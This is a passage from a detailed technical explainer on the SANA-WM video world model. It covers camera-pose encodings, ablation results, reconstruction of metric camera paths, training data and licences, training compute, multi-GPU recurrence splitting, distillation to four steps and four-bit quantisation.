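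Units don't cancel in this way. The same slide written in centimetres is a shift of 10, so a model trained on paths with mixed units would see contradictory examples of how far a step goes. *EchoWM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later world model from a different team that also uses UCPE, deals with this by dividing all translations by a single number, the 90th percentile across training clips of the camera's farthest distance from its start. SANA-WM's training paths are instead in metres, or close to it, because of how the team recovered them from the videos.

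The cancellation is exact for softmax attention but incomplete in SANA-WM's GDN blocks. The delta rule, which corrects what the memory already holds, also compares keys with one another. Both keys in such a comparison carry an inverse matrix, so the result is

k̃ᵢ·k̃ⱼ = kᵢᵀ(Dᵢ⁻¹)ᵀDⱼ⁻¹kⱼ

This changes if the world's origin moves, but not if the whole world is rotated. Starting every path at the same origin makes the comparisons consistent from clip to clip, though they still depend on how far the camera has travelled.

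### Shared gates, separate projections

The camera branch computes queries, keys and values with its own projection layers because it compares tokens by viewpoint, while the main branch compares them by content. It shares the main branch's decay gate γ and update gates β, so both memories fade at the same rate, and a token that strongly overwrites one also strongly overwrites the other. Zhu and colleagues don't explain this choice. Sharing the gates saves some parameters and prevents the camera branch from retaining the geometry of frames that have mostly faded from the main branch's memory, but it also prevents the camera branch from keeping geometry longer when that would help.

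The two branches run side by side, and the model adds their outputs. Zhang and colleagues chose the same arrangement for UCPE because changing the position encoding inside a trained attention layer could disturb what the layer has learned. They also tried placing the camera attention before or after the main attention, and describe both as noticeably worse. This matches their results for placing it after, which raised the rotation error from 4.12 to 4.68 degrees. But placing it before lowered the error to 4.03 degrees, and the other scores were only slightly worse.

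The camera branch doesn't need to be large. Zhang and colleagues shrank the tokens in the branch to an eighth of their original width, so it added about 0.5% to the size of their base model. A branch that kept half the original width added four times as many parameters, but the rotation error fell only from 4.12 to 3.69 degrees, and the picture quality scores got worse.

### Plücker rays for the frames in between

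The fine branch describes every ray by six numbers, known as its Plücker coordinates:

ρ = (d, o × d)

The first three numbers are the ray's direction, and the last three are its moment, the cross product of the camera centre and the direction. The moment would be the same if any other point on the ray replaced the camera centre. The moment's length is the distance from the world's origin to the line along which the ray lies.

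For the camera at (1, 0, 0) that looks along (0, 0, 1), the moment is

(1, 0, 0) × (0, 0, 1) = (0, −1, 0)

After the slide to (1.1, 0, 0), the moment is (0, −1.1, 0). The camera didn't turn, so the ray's direction is the same and only one of the six numbers changes. A step forward to (1, 0, 0.1) instead changes none of them, because the camera moves along the ray. At other pixels the step does change the numbers. For example, the moment of a ray along (0.6, 0, 0.8) goes from (0, −0.8, 0) to (0, −0.74, 0). The model therefore needs the rays of the whole picture to determine how the camera moved.

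For each latent frame, SANA-WM computes these six numbers at every pixel of all eight video frames and stacks them into 48 channels. An embedding layer turns the stack into one vector per token. Each of the 20 blocks then passes that vector through its own projection and adds the result to the token right after self-attention. The jerk to the left and back, which the coarse branch can't register, changes this input because the middle frames have different directions from those at the ends.

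*GaussVid* (2026), which uses a video model to repair 3D scenes built from a few photographs, also groups its camera data in time to match the latent frames. It then processes the moment and the direction in separate streams, because the moment changes with position while the direction depends on rotation and the lens.

Unlike UCPE, Plücker coordinates depend on where the origin is. If every x coordinate is 5 higher, the moments in the example become (0, −6, 0) and (0, −6.1, 0), although the camera makes the same movement. Li and colleagues compared both kinds of encoding on a task in which a network draws a scene from a new viewpoint. The match to the real view scored 20.48 decibels with Plücker input and 22.80 with PRoPE (higher is better). *EchoWM* leaves out Plücker input partly because of this dependence on the origin. The dependence probably does less harm in SANA-WM, where UCPE already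 supplies the larger movements. The fine branch mainly adds the differences between the eight frames, and the difference of 0.1 in the example is the same wherever the origin is.

### Why both branches start at zero

Zhu and colleagues add camera control to a model that can already generate video. New layers with random weights would put noise into all 20 blocks at once and could undo part of that training. After self-attention, each token receives the sum

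main attention + W_c · camera attention + W_p · Plücker embedding

and both W_c and W_p start out as zero. On the first training step, the network therefore produces exactly what it produced before. W_c can still learn at once, because its gradient (the direction in which training adjusts it) depends on the output of the camera attention, which isn't zero. The layers behind it start to learn one step later, when W_c has moved away from zero.

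The paper's description of the fine branch can't be quite complete. According to the paper, the embedding layer and the projections W_p both start at zero. The gradient of W_p is proportional to the embedding, and the gradient of the embedding layer is proportional to W_p, so both gradients would be zero and neither layer would ever change. Since adding Plücker rays did improve camera control in the team's tests, the working code presumably starts one of these layers with nonzero values or gives the embedding a second route into the network.

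### Five kinds of camera input compared

To find out which parts matter, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned five versions of the model for 10,000 steps each and generated five-second clips with each version. They took the starting images and camera paths from OmniWorld, a synthetic dataset, using only videos they had held out of training. They estimated the camera path from each generated clip and compared it with the requested one. They also computed the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of generated and real videos. Lower values are better in every column.

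| Camera input | Rotation error | Translation error | FVD |
| - | - | - | - |
| None | 16.93° | 0.2347 | 348.93 |
| Plücker only | 16.02° | 0.2340 | 339.45 |
| PRoPE | 6.29° | 0.1857 | 326.70 |
| UCPE only | 7.73° | 0.1350 | 314.88 |
| UCPE and Plücker | 6.21° | 0.1162 | 320.80 |

Most of the improvement comes from building the camera into attention. UCPE alone cuts the rotation error by more than half, while Plücker rays alone barely change it. *Boosting Camera Motion Control for Video Diffusion Transformers* (Cheong, Ceylan and colleagues, 2024) offers one explanation for the weak Plücker result. It found that camera signals weaken in transformers, which use more numbers to represent each token than the older networks in earlier camera-control methods, and that Plücker coordinates help only slightly.

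The gap might narrow with longer training. When Li and colleagues trained their own models with about 100 times as much compute, the advantage of PRoPE over Plücker input shrank from 2.3 to 0.9 decibels. Plücker rays can also work well by themselves. Zhang and colleagues tested AC3D, which relies on them, on house-tour videos from RealEstate10K, the dataset it was trained on. Its rotation error was 0.62 degrees, close to the 0.56 degrees of their own UCPE model, which was not trained on that dataset.

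Adding Plücker rays to UCPE lowers the rotation error by a fifth and the translation error by 14%. This fits the idea that UCPE misses motion inside the latent frame, but the test doesn't isolate that cause. Zhu and colleagues could have separated the benefit of the extra poses from that of a second kind of camera input by giving the fine branch one pose repeated eight times. Li and colleagues found that ray input and relative encoding complement each other even for still images, which have no in-between frames to recover.

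The choice of UCPE over PRoPE is also less clear than the bottom row suggests. PRoPE alone comes within 0.08 degrees of the full design on rotation, a difference too small to mean much without repeated runs, but its translation error is 60% higher. The comparison has no version that combines PRoPE with Plücker rays, so it can't show which encoding works better with the fine branch. UCPE beat PRoPE on both rotation and translation in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but those clips included lens distortion, which PRoPE can't represent.

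UCPE alone has the best FVD, about 2% lower than the combination. *CRePE* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Its encoding accounts for several possible distances along each ray, whereas UCPE includes no depth. CRePE beat UCPE on most measures, but UCPE had a slightly better FVD, 463.5 against 465.3. In SANA-WM, better camera control seems worth the small loss in FVD.

A five-second test doesn't show how the two branches behave over a minute. In five seconds, errors have little time to build up and the camera has little time to return to an earlier view. The inputs also stay small, because the Plücker moments grow with the camera's distance from its starting point. At the default 0.05 units per frame, a camera moving straight ahead travels four units in five seconds and 48 in a minute. The change from one frame to the next stays the same size, so the fine branch has to detect smaller and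 smaller relative differences as the clip goes on.

Zhu and colleagues did not run a minute-long test with either camera branch removed. However, their one-minute results for the finished model show that camera accuracy depends on more than the encoding. Before refinement, the AR variant's rotation error is two to three times the bidirectional variant's, although both have the same camera branches.

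## Preparing the training videos

Both camera branches train on clips labeled with the camera's pose in every frame. Few uploaded videos include this data, so Zhu and colleagues had to reconstruct most of the poses from the images. They took footage from five public collections and ended up with 212,975 clips.

### Why the paths are in metres

Images alone don't determine how far a camera has moved. A camera that slides one metre past a house records the same images as one that slides two centimetres past a 1:50 model of it. A path reconstructed only from images can therefore have the right shape but a different unit in every clip, and the camera branches can't learn the length of a step from mixed units. When every path is in metres, the default keyboard speed of 0.05 units per frame is 0.8 metres a second, a slow walk.

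To recover the paths, the team adapted the Video Pose Engine (ViPE), which Huang, Zhou and colleagues described in *ViPE* (2025). ViPE first estimates the lens from four frames. It then picks keyframes, adding a new one whenever the view has moved far enough. A neural network predicts the optical flow between pairs of keyframes, meaning how far each point of the picture shifts from one to the other. For a pixel u in keyframe i, ViPE compares this prediction with what the current estimate of the geometry implies for keyframe j:

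r(u) = Π(Tⱼ⁻¹TᵢΠ⁻¹(u, Dᵢ(u))) − (u + Fᵢⱼ(u))

Here Π⁻¹ turns the pixel and its depth Dᵢ(u) into a point in space, the poses Tᵢ and Tⱼ convert that point to the other camera's coordinates, and Π projects it back onto the image. Fᵢⱼ(u) is the predicted shift. ViPE uses bundle adjustment, which adjusts the poses, depths and lens parameters together to make these errors small across all connected keyframes. It then computes the poses of the remaining frames from their nearest keyframes.

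Doubling every depth and every camera movement leaves r(u) unchanged, so the flow can't determine the scale. ViPE therefore also penalises depths that differ from those predicted by a second network, which was trained to estimate distance in metres from a single image. It masks people, cars and other movable things, since their motion would otherwise look like camera motion. Huang, Zhou and colleagues ran ViPE forwards and backwards on 60 web videos and compared the two camera paths. Masking cut the disagreement from 1.35% to 1.05% of the path's length.

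### What the team changed in ViPE

Zhu and colleagues found ViPE's depth estimates unstable on long videos. Its original depth network processes each frame separately, so the estimated scale can jump from one frame to the next. They replaced that network with two models. Pi3X processes many frames together and keeps their depths consistent, but its Hugging Face page, *Pi3X*, describes its metric scale as approximate. MoGe-2 processes only one frame at a time but gives a more reliable estimate in metres.

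To combine them, the team computes one scale factor s per frame. With pᵢ for Pi3X's depth at pixel i and mᵢ for MoGe-2's, s is the number that minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ(s·pᵢ − mᵢ)²

which gives

s = Σᵢ wᵢpᵢmᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ²

The weight wᵢ is one divided by the depth, so that the distant background, where errors in metres are largest, doesn't dominate the fit. The paper's formula doesn't specify which model's depth this is. If it is Pi3X's, s is the sum of MoGe-2's depths divided by the sum of Pi3X's. For three pixels with Pi3X depths of 1, 2 and 5 and MoGe-2 depths of 2.2, 3.8 and 10, s is 16/8 = 2.

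A moving average then smooths the factor over time, with 99% of the weight on the previous value and 1% on the new one. If MoGe-2 overestimates the scale by 20% in a single frame, the average moves by only 0.2%. But an error in the starting value takes 69 frames to halve.

Zhu and colleagues also changed how ViPE models the lens. ViPE assumes one focal length for the whole video, the same horizontally and vertically, with the optical centre in the middle of the picture. Internet videos contain zooms, crops and stretched pixels, so the modified version's bundle adjustment solves for two focal lengths and an optical centre in every frame. With these extra variables, the software could confuse zooming in with walking forward when nothing is close to the camera. Both enlarge the picture, and they differ only in that walking enlarges near objects more than far ones.

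It's hard to say how accurate the resulting paths are, because Zhu and colleagues don't report position errors for their modified version of ViPE. The original's average error was 3.6 centimetres on a set of static indoor recordings and 9.2 metres on long driving sequences, where three rival methods were off by more than 20 metres.

### When the depth or the path is already known

The team uses the full procedure for ordinary video, namely the internet videos in the SpatialVID-HQ and MiraData collections and the walking footage in the Sekai collection. OmniWorld's synthetic scenes come with exact depth, so the team feeds that into ViPE instead of predicted depth and uses MoGe-2 only to convert the result into metres.

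Two of the sources, Sekai's game recordings and DL3DV (videos of real places filmed for 3D reconstruction), already have camera paths. The team keeps these paths and also uses Pi3X to predict the scene and camera positions. The team then finds the single rotation, shift and scale factor that best align the two sets of positions, leaving out the worst-fitting fifth.

Sources differ on where the metric scale comes from in this case. Zhu and colleagues say it comes from Pi3X. *SolarWM* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), an open world-model project that adopted the same annotation design, treats the supplied path as already metric and fits the Pi3X scene to it. If the scale comes from Pi3X, it is only approximate for 24,132 clips, because this mode does not use MoGe-2.

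### The corpus

| Source | Footage | Clip length | Clips | Hours | Camera path |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| SpatialVID-HQ | Real | 10 s | 158,369 | 440 | Recovered |
| DL3DV | Real | 10 s | 5,691 | 16 | Supplied |
| DL3DV, rendered | Synthetic | 60 s | 14,881 | 248 | Supplied |
| OmniWorld | Synthetic | 60 s | 1,720 | 29 | Recovered from known depth |
| Sekai Game | Synthetic | 60 s | 3,560 | 59 | Supplied |
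| Sekai Walking-HQ | Real | 60 s | 9,767 | 163 | Recovered |
| MiraData | Real | 60 s | 18,987 | 316 | Recovered |
| Total | | | 212,975 | 1,271 | |

SANA-WM's training set contains about 213K video clips, but only 48,915 of them last a minute. These add up to about 815 hours, while the other 164,060 clips last ten seconds each and add up to about 456 hours. Real footage accounts for 59% of the minute-long clips, and the rest come from games, synthetic scenes and renderings.

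Zhu and colleagues don't explain how they handled ten-second clips in one-minute training. Their schedule lists the whole corpus for the main one-minute stage, with a clip length of one minute. They may have mixed lengths, padded the short clips or left them out. The stage runs for 31,000 steps of 32 clips, or 992,000 draws. That averages fewer than five draws per clip across the whole corpus, or about 20 if only the minute-long clips were used. A later stage uses roughly 50,000 "high-quality" one-minute clips. The corpus holds about that many minute-long clips, so there can't have been much further selection unless some of the material came from elsewhere.

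Some of the footage may also repeat. NVIDIA has released part of the game data in Efficient-Large-Model's *SANA-WM Example Training Dataset*, which holds 1,618 clips of 961 frames. The folder name contains "ovl640", which probably means neighbouring clips overlap by 640 frames. Each clip would then start 321 frames after the previous one, and most moments would appear in three clips, so the 59 hours of game footage would come from about 20 hours of play.

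Those 1,618 clips are less than 1% of the corpus, and Huang, Fang and colleagues found no other public SANA-WM training data when they checked in August 2026. Anyone who wants to reproduce the training has to rebuild the rest. The nearest substitute is *SolarWM-Data* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which has 1.43 million annotated clips, many from the same collections. To reconstruct 11 of its 14 parts, users have to obtain the original videos themselves. They can instead request access to the raw files or use compressed versions made for other models.

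### Rendering minute-long clips from 3D scenes

DL3DV has many well-filmed places but no native one-minute videos, so the team made its own from 3D Gaussian splat reconstructions, which represent each scene as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs. A program can draw this cloud from any viewpoint, so the team could move a virtual camera through the scene for a full minute and know its exact pose in every frame.

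For each scene, the program generates 40 candidate paths. Ten stay close to the views in the original recording. The other 30 include orbits, spirals, fly-throughs, random walks, crane shots and pendulum swings. These can bring the camera back to a place it has already shown, which is rare in walking videos.

A splat reconstruction is only reliable in the area the original cameras filmed, and the renderer produces holes and smears elsewhere. The program therefore scales each path to the scene, keeps it within that area and smooths it. Before rendering the clip, it tests every tenth frame. At least 70% of the tested frames must contain enough blobs, and the program rejects views in which more than 65% of the tiles in a 32-by-32 grid are empty. After rendering, it discards clips in which over 30% of the frames are nearly blank.

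Zhu and colleagues clean up the surviving clips with DiFix3D, a diffusion model that repairs splat renderings in a single step. It processes each frame separately, without a reference photograph. It can remove smears and floating specks, but the details it adds may differ between neighbouring frames, so some flicker may remain. The clips then go through another round of checks for colour saturation, cuts, motion and black areas in the first frame.

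The selection appears to have been strict. *SpatialVID* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists 10,510 videos for DL3DV. At forty paths per video, there would be about 420,000 candidates, and the 14,881 finished clips would be 3.5% of them. The actual share depends on how many scenes the team used and whether it rendered every path that passed. The renderings still make up 30% of all the minute-long clips. They show frozen scenes, so they can teach the model how a place looks from many angles but not how people or traffic move through it.

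### Filtering the clips

The filters remove clips that are ugly, chaotic or nearly motionless, or whose camera path looks wrong. For most sources, a motion score from the video tool FFmpeg must be between 0.5 and 50, but the minimum for rendered clips is 6. Optical flow, measured separately, must be at least 3, with a maximum of 50 to 100 depending on the source. Clips must also meet a minimum score from DOVER, a model that rates video quality from 0 to 1. The minimum is 0.35 for SpatialVID, 0.4 for MiraData and 0.25 for game recordings. The vision-language model Qwen3.5 counts people, vehicles and animals. The limit is 10 for SpatialVID and 25 for Sekai's walking videos, many of which would otherwise fail because they show busy streets.

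Three further checks apply to the camera data of every source:

| Check | Limit |
| - | - |
| Horizontal and vertical field of view | 25° to 120° |
| Difference between the two focal lengths, relative to their average | At most 0.20 |
| Standard deviation of the scale factor, divided by its mean | At most 2.0 |

The limit on scale is very loose. A clip whose scale factor switched between 0.5 and 1.5 would have a value of 0.5 and pass, although the same step would be three times as long in one half as in the other. The check only removes clips with severe scale errors, and the moving average is meant to correct smaller ones. The released program also enforces the field-of-view limits. If the user doesn't supply the lens details, it estimates them from the starting image and stops if the result falls outside the range.

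The SANA-WM paper doesn't give the number of clips each filter removed. Huang, Fang and colleagues give these counts for their own filters, which use many of the same measures with somewhat different thresholds. They rejected 85% of their MiraData clips, 38% of SpatialVID and 17% of the Sekai walking videos. They also used a video model to erase people and vehicles from copies of the clips, because their motion is unrelated to the camera's and the user can't control it. SANA-WM's training clips keep their pedestrians, up to the limits above.

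### Why the captions leave out the camera

Each clip also needs a caption. SpatialVID comes with captions, but Wang and colleagues wrote them to describe camera movement in detail. In one example, the camera "smoothly advances down a cobbled path" and then moves left. If SANA-WM trained on that sentence, it could infer part of the camera's movement from the text and rely less on the poses. Camera control might then be weak when a user supplied a path but didn't describe it in the prompt.

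Zhu and colleagues therefore use captions that describe objects, layout and appearance but leave out phrases such as "pan left". They adopted the idea from LingBot-World, another open world model. Leaving out camera movement also avoids errors, since language models are unreliable at judging it. Wang and colleagues show a clip in which the camera pans left, but Google's Gemini first captioned it as panning right. They corrected such mistakes with the recovered camera poses. The reasoning behind scene-only captions is sound, but the SANA-WM paper doesn't test them against ordinary captions, so their effect on camera accuracy is unknown.

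### Terms of use and gaps in coverage

"Public" video doesn't mean video that anyone may use for any purpose. Zhu and colleagues list the terms they found for each source and tool:

| Material | Terms |
| - | - |
| SpatialVID-HQ, OmniWorld | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, which rules out commercial use |
| DL3DV | The project's own terms |
| Sekai | No standard licence found |
| MiraData | GPL-3.0 for the repository; the videos may have separate terms |
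| ViPE, Qwen3.5 | Apache 2.0 |
| Pi3X | BSD-3-Clause for the code, CC BY-NC 4.0 for the weights |
| MoGe-2 | MIT and Apache-style terms for the code; separate terms may cover the weights |
| DiFix3D | NVIDIA terms for research and non-commercial use |

The entry for Sekai is less restrictive than the terms NVIDIA attached to the game clips it released. According to Efficient-Large-Model, the official Sekai terms allow only non-commercial research and cover the compressed latents as well as the videos. Counting Sekai, at least 81% of the clips in the corpus come from sources that exclude commercial use. A company that wanted to retrain SANA-WM for a product would need other data or permission from the rights holders. NVIDIA's released weights have their own licence.

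Zhu and colleagues warn that the model inherits the biases of its videos and of the tools that filtered and captioned them. They advise against assuming that it works equally well across cultures, environments, unusual viewpoints or sensitive scenes with people. Three quarters of the clips come from SpatialVID, which Wang and colleagues built by searching YouTube for words such as "walk", "tour" and "drone". They removed videos with poor light, strong wide-angle distortion or a foreground full of people or traffic, because these make it hard to recover the camera's path. SANA-WM was therefore probably trained on much less footage of dark rooms and dense crowds than of sunny streets filmed on walking tours.

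## Training the model and making it fast

Zhu and colleagues trained the generator in four phases on 64 H100 GPUs, starting from a version of SANA-Video they had already adapted to the LTX-2 VAE. The first two phases used five-second videos from SANA-Video's fine-tuning set, and the last two used the clips with camera paths.

| Phase | Clip length | Training steps | Clips per step | Learning rate | Time |
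| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| Frame-wise GDN | 5 s | 30,000 | 64 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.75 days |
| Hybrid attention | 5 s | 30,000 | 64 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 days |
| One-minute video and camera control | 1 min | 31,000 | 32 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 days |
| Fine-tuning on about 50,000 selected clips | 1 min | 10,000 | 32 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 days |

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, drops to a fifth of its earlier value for the one-minute phases. This helps the model keep what it learned from short video.

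### Why short clips come first

A network with a new kind of attention needs many training steps to adjust, and each step takes much less compute on short clips. In the hybrid phase, a five-second clip took about 6 GPU-seconds, while a minute-long clip in the next phase took about 45. At that rate, running the first two phases on the same number of minute-long clips would have taken roughly a month instead of 4.75 days.

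GPU time rose by a smaller factor than the number of tokens, which is eleven times higher for a one-minute video. This is probably partly because the team compressed the long videos in advance and stored the latent frames, so the GPUs didn't have to run the VAE during the one-minute phases. The team also wrote its own GPU programs for the GDN blocks. These combine the normalisation, key scaling, camera transformations and recurrent scan, so the GPU doesn't write every intermediate result to memory and read it back. Zhu and colleagues put the speedup at 1.5 to 2 times.

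They also found failures easier to diagnose on short clips. In the key-scaling test, for example, two of the three versions broke down within 16 steps on 81-frame clips. The same breakdown in a one-minute run with camera control would have had many more possible causes.

### What the 15 days leave out

The four phases add up to 15.25 days, or about 23,400 GPU-hours. This matches the "15 days on 64 H100s" in the paper's abstract, so the abstract's figure covers these four phases and nothing else. The rest is harder to find because the paper's text and its schedule number the stages differently:

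| Work | Stage in the text | Stage in the schedule | GPU-hours |
| - | - | - | - |
| Training SANA-Video | – | – | 18,432 |
| Adapting the model to the LTX-2 VAE | 1 | – | 5,376 |
| Frame-wise GDN | 2 | 1 | 4,224 |
| Hybrid attention | 2 | 2 | 3,072 |
| One-minute video and camera control | 3 | 3 | 12,288 |
| Fine-tuning on selected clips | – | 4 | 3,840 |
| Chunk-causal fine-tuning and distillation | 4 | – | Not stated |

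"Stage 4" is the most confusing label because it means fine-tuning on selected clips in the schedule, but in the text it means turning the bidirectional model into the AR and streaming variants. The schedule doesn't include that second kind of work, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how long it took or what it cost. NVlabs' guide calls the 15 days "pre-training", which is more accurate than the abstract's "training".

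Adapting the model to the VAE took another 3.5 days on the same 64 GPUs. Training SANA-Video took about 12 days on 64 H100s, according to Chen and colleagues, although part of that time may have gone into its own long-video version. Together, these roughly double the total to about 47,000 GPU-hours. That total excludes the compute used to train the SANA image model that SANA-Video started from, to recover the camera paths, and to train LTX-2, which supplies both the VAE and the refiner's 17B base.

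The count of 213,000 training clips also leaves out the data used to train SANA-Video. Chen and colleagues trained that model on about 10 million images and then on about 10 million five-second clips, some of them from an internal dataset. Most of what SANA-WM learned about how things look and move probably comes from that earlier training.

SANA-Video's weights are public, so other researchers can repeat the work from the same starting point as Zhu and colleagues. They would need about 28,800 GPU-hours for the VAE adaptation and the four phases, plus more for the faster variants.

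### Splitting one clip between two GPUs

In the one-minute phases, two GPUs share each clip, so 64 GPUs process only 32 clips per step. Each GPU takes about half of the latent frames, a method called context parallelism. This is awkward for a recurrence because GPU B, which has the second half, needs the memory state that GPU A reaches at the end of the first half, and would normally have to wait.

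Zhu and colleagues avoid the wait by using the form of the GDN update, Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Mₜ + Uₜ. This is an affine function of the old state, meaning that it multiplies the state by one matrix and adds another. Two affine updates in a row make a single affine update:

S₂ = (S₀M₁ + U₁)M₂ + U₂ = S₀(M₁M₂) + (U₁M₂ + U₂)

The same is true of sixty. Each GPU can therefore reduce its whole half of the clip to two matrices before it knows its starting state. C is the product of all its transitions M, and H is the state it would reach from an empty start:

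S_end = S_start C + H

GPU A does start with an empty state, so its final state is simply H_A. For GPU B this gives

S_start = H_A

S_end = H_A C_B + H_B

Both GPUs compute their C and H at the same time and exchange them. GPU B then has its true starting state and can calculate the outputs for its frames.

Splitting the frames between GPUs gives the same result as processing them on one, apart from rounding. For an example with ordinary numbers, if four frames each have M = 0.5 and U = 1, one GPU processing them in order gets the states 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. With two frames per GPU, H_A and H_B are both 1.5 and C_B is 0.25, so the final state is 1.5 × 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.875. The method also works for more than two GPUs, with a third starting from H_A C_B + H_B.

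For the main attention, the summaries C and H together hold about 500,000 numbers per block, whereas the keys and values for half a minute of video hold about 240 million. The backward scan can use the same method with the GPUs in reverse order. The GPUs also exchange a few frames across each boundary for the convolutions that mix neighbouring frames.

The shortcut doesn't help with the five softmax blocks. They have no fixed-size state to pass on, so the GPUs have to exchange far more data for them. Zhu and colleagues describe the split only for the recurrence and the convolutions.

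### From whole clips to chunks

The finished bidirectional model is slow. Zhu and colleagues found that it generates 29.5 one-minute clips an hour on eight H100s, or about 16 minutes per clip if each GPU works on its own clip. To get a faster model, they start with chunk-causal fine-tuning, which produces the AR variant.

A network that has relied on later frames needs further training to work without them. The change affects the backward scan and also stops the convolutions from using frames from the next chunk.

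Chen and colleagues had already done this for SANA-Video, with 10,000 steps on about a million five-second clips. During training they gave each chunk at least as much noise as the one before it. This resembles generation, where earlier chunks are finished while the current one is still noisy. This version scored 83.70 on VBench, compared with 82.00 for one with random noise levels. Zhu and colleagues don't say whether they used the same scheme for SANA-WM.

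This change doesn't save any time by itself. The AR variant produces 24.1 clips an hour on eight GPUs, or about one every 20 minutes per GPU. That is slower than the bidirectional variant, probably because small chunks use the GPU less efficiently. But a viewer can watch the first chunk while the model works on the next, and the user can choose later camera movements as the video is generated.

The change lowers quality, mostly in camera control. On the simple paths of SANA-WM-Bench, the average rotation error rises from 3.11 to 7.59 degrees, and on the hard paths from 3.17 to 10.02. Imaging quality also degrades faster, falling by 3.79 points over the minute on simple paths instead of 2.25. A model that can't look ahead can't adjust early frames to fit later ones, and its errors carry over into the frames that follow.

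### From 60 steps to four

During chunk-causal fine-tuning, the chunks before the current one come from real video, so the model still doesn't learn to cope with errors in its own output, a problem known as exposure bias.

Self-forcing trains the model on its own rollouts. The model generates a video chunk by chunk, as it would for a user, and training then adjusts its weights based on the result. This way, the model can learn to continue from small errors, such as a slightly wrong wall or a shifted colour, without making them worse.

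Such a rollout has no real video to match frame by frame, so the training needs another way to judge it. SGLang's guide identifies the method in the released streaming checkpoint as distribution matching distillation (DMD). Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, describe how DMD works in LongLive-2.0, another NVIDIA video model. It uses three networks:

- The generator produces the video in a few steps.
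- The real-score network is the teacher. For a noisy version of the video, it estimates the direction that leads towards good video. Its weights don't change.
- The fake-score network makes the same estimate for the generator's own current output, and keeps training on that output.

Training pushes the generated video x in the direction

s_real(xₜ) − s_fake(xₜ)

where xₜ is the video with noise added, and s_real and s_fake are the two estimates. If the generator's videos look too smooth, for instance, the fake-score network learns to expect smooth pictures and the teacher doesn't, so the difference points towards more texture. Once the generator's videos are statistically like the teacher's, the two estimates cancel out and the push stops. The generator doesn't have to imitate the teacher's 60 small steps, and can learn to get there in four.

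The three networks take a lot of memory. In LongLive-2.0, which has 5 billion parameters, they took up to 70.5 GB on each GPU before the team compressed them. Softmax attention adds a growing KV cache, so the original Self-Forcing method kept its rollouts to five seconds, as Chen and colleagues explain. Their SANA-Video has a recurrent state of constant size, so they could train it on rollouts of up to a minute, for 9,000 steps. SANA-WM has the same advantage in its 15 GDN blocks. If its one-minute bidirectional model also served as the teacher, which seems likely, the streaming variant could learn from minute-long examples.

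The streaming variant cuts the number of passes through the network by more than it cuts the number of steps. With guidance, the bidirectional variant's 60 steps take 120 passes. SGLang's settings for the streaming variant turn guidance off, so each of its four steps takes one pass. SANA-Video makes one more pass over each finished chunk to record it in memory. If SANA-WM does this too, the streaming variant needs five passes instead of about 120, or 24 times fewer.

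Zhu and colleagues plot the speedup in four stages: the 60-step AR model, the four-step model, the same model with a limited attention window, and finally the version with four-bit numbers. The first stage takes about 20 minutes per clip on an H100, judging by the throughput above, while the last takes 34 seconds for denoising on an RTX 5090. Assuming the AR variant also uses guidance, a 24-fold cut would reduce 20 minutes to about 50 seconds. Distillation therefore probably accounts for most of the gain, and the other changes and the different GPU for the rest.

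With four large steps, the model has fewer chances to correct a bad start than with 60 small ones. Distilled models can also lose fine detail or produce less varied results, because DMD favors videos to which the teacher assigns high probability. The main quality scores in the SANA-WM paper are for the 60-step AR variant, so readers need outside work such as *HLA-WM* to judge the quality of the four-step version.

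### Keeping the softmax memory constant

In the AR variant, the softmax blocks' cache grows with the clip. Each new chunk attends to the whole cache, so the time per chunk grows too. The streaming variant keeps cache size and time per chunk constant by limiting these blocks to the first latent frame, which serves as an attention sink, and a window of recent latent frames.

The term comes from language models. Softmax weights always add up to 1, so they can't all be near zero even when no token is relevant, and trained models tend to put the excess weight on the earliest tokens. Dropping those tokens can quickly degrade the output. In SANA-WM, the first latent frame is also the user's image, which contains no generated errors and so gives later chunks a clean reference for colours and style.

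Each latent frame takes up about 39 MB across the main attention of the five blocks. With a window of 12 latent frames (six seconds), for example, the blocks would store 13 frames, or about 0.5 GB, however long the video ran. Users of SGLang's live interface can change the size of the sink and the cache.

The window probably weakens scene memory, because it removes most of the softmax blocks' exact long-range recall. If the camera returns to the view in the starting image, the blocks can still attend to that image. But if it returns to a doorway that first appeared at second twenty and has since left the window, any information about the doorway must come from the GDN state. A test in which the camera always returns to the start could miss this loss.

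### Four-bit numbers

The last step stores and multiplies numbers in NVFP4, NVIDIA's four-bit format, instead of the usual 16 bits. Each four-bit number can take only 15 values: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. To represent other values, NVFP4 divides the numbers into blocks of 16 and gives each block its own eight-bit scale. The whole table of numbers also shares a 32-bit scale. The block scales add half a bit per number, for a total of about 4.5 bits.

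If the largest value in a block is 1.5, the scale is 0.25, because 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. A value of 0.6 is then divided by the scale to give 2.4, rounded to 2, and decoded as 0.5. If the largest value is 12 instead, the scale is 2, and the same 0.6 is decoded as 1. An extreme value therefore makes the other 15 values in its block less precise, but does not affect other blocks. MXFP4, an alternative format, uses blocks of 32 and restricts their scales to powers of two, so it rounds more coarsely.

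Numbers stored in fewer bits take less time to move from memory. The arithmetic is also up to four times as fast with four bits as with 16 on GPUs that can multiply four-bit numbers directly. Direct four-bit multiplication requires NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the RTX 5090 but not the H100. Both the weights and the activations (the numbers that pass through the network) must be in four bits, so the program has to convert the activations before every multiplication, which cancels some of the speedup.

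On SANA-Video, the switch to four-bit precision cut the time to generate a five-second 720p clip on an RTX 5090 from 71 to 29 seconds. Chen and colleagues used four bits for most of the large matrix multiplications. They kept the normalisation layers, the temporal convolutions and the layers that compute keys and values from the text prompt at higher precision, because errors there could build up. They also used SVDQuant, which moves extreme values into a small separate component. They describe the result as indistinguishable from the 16-bit version.

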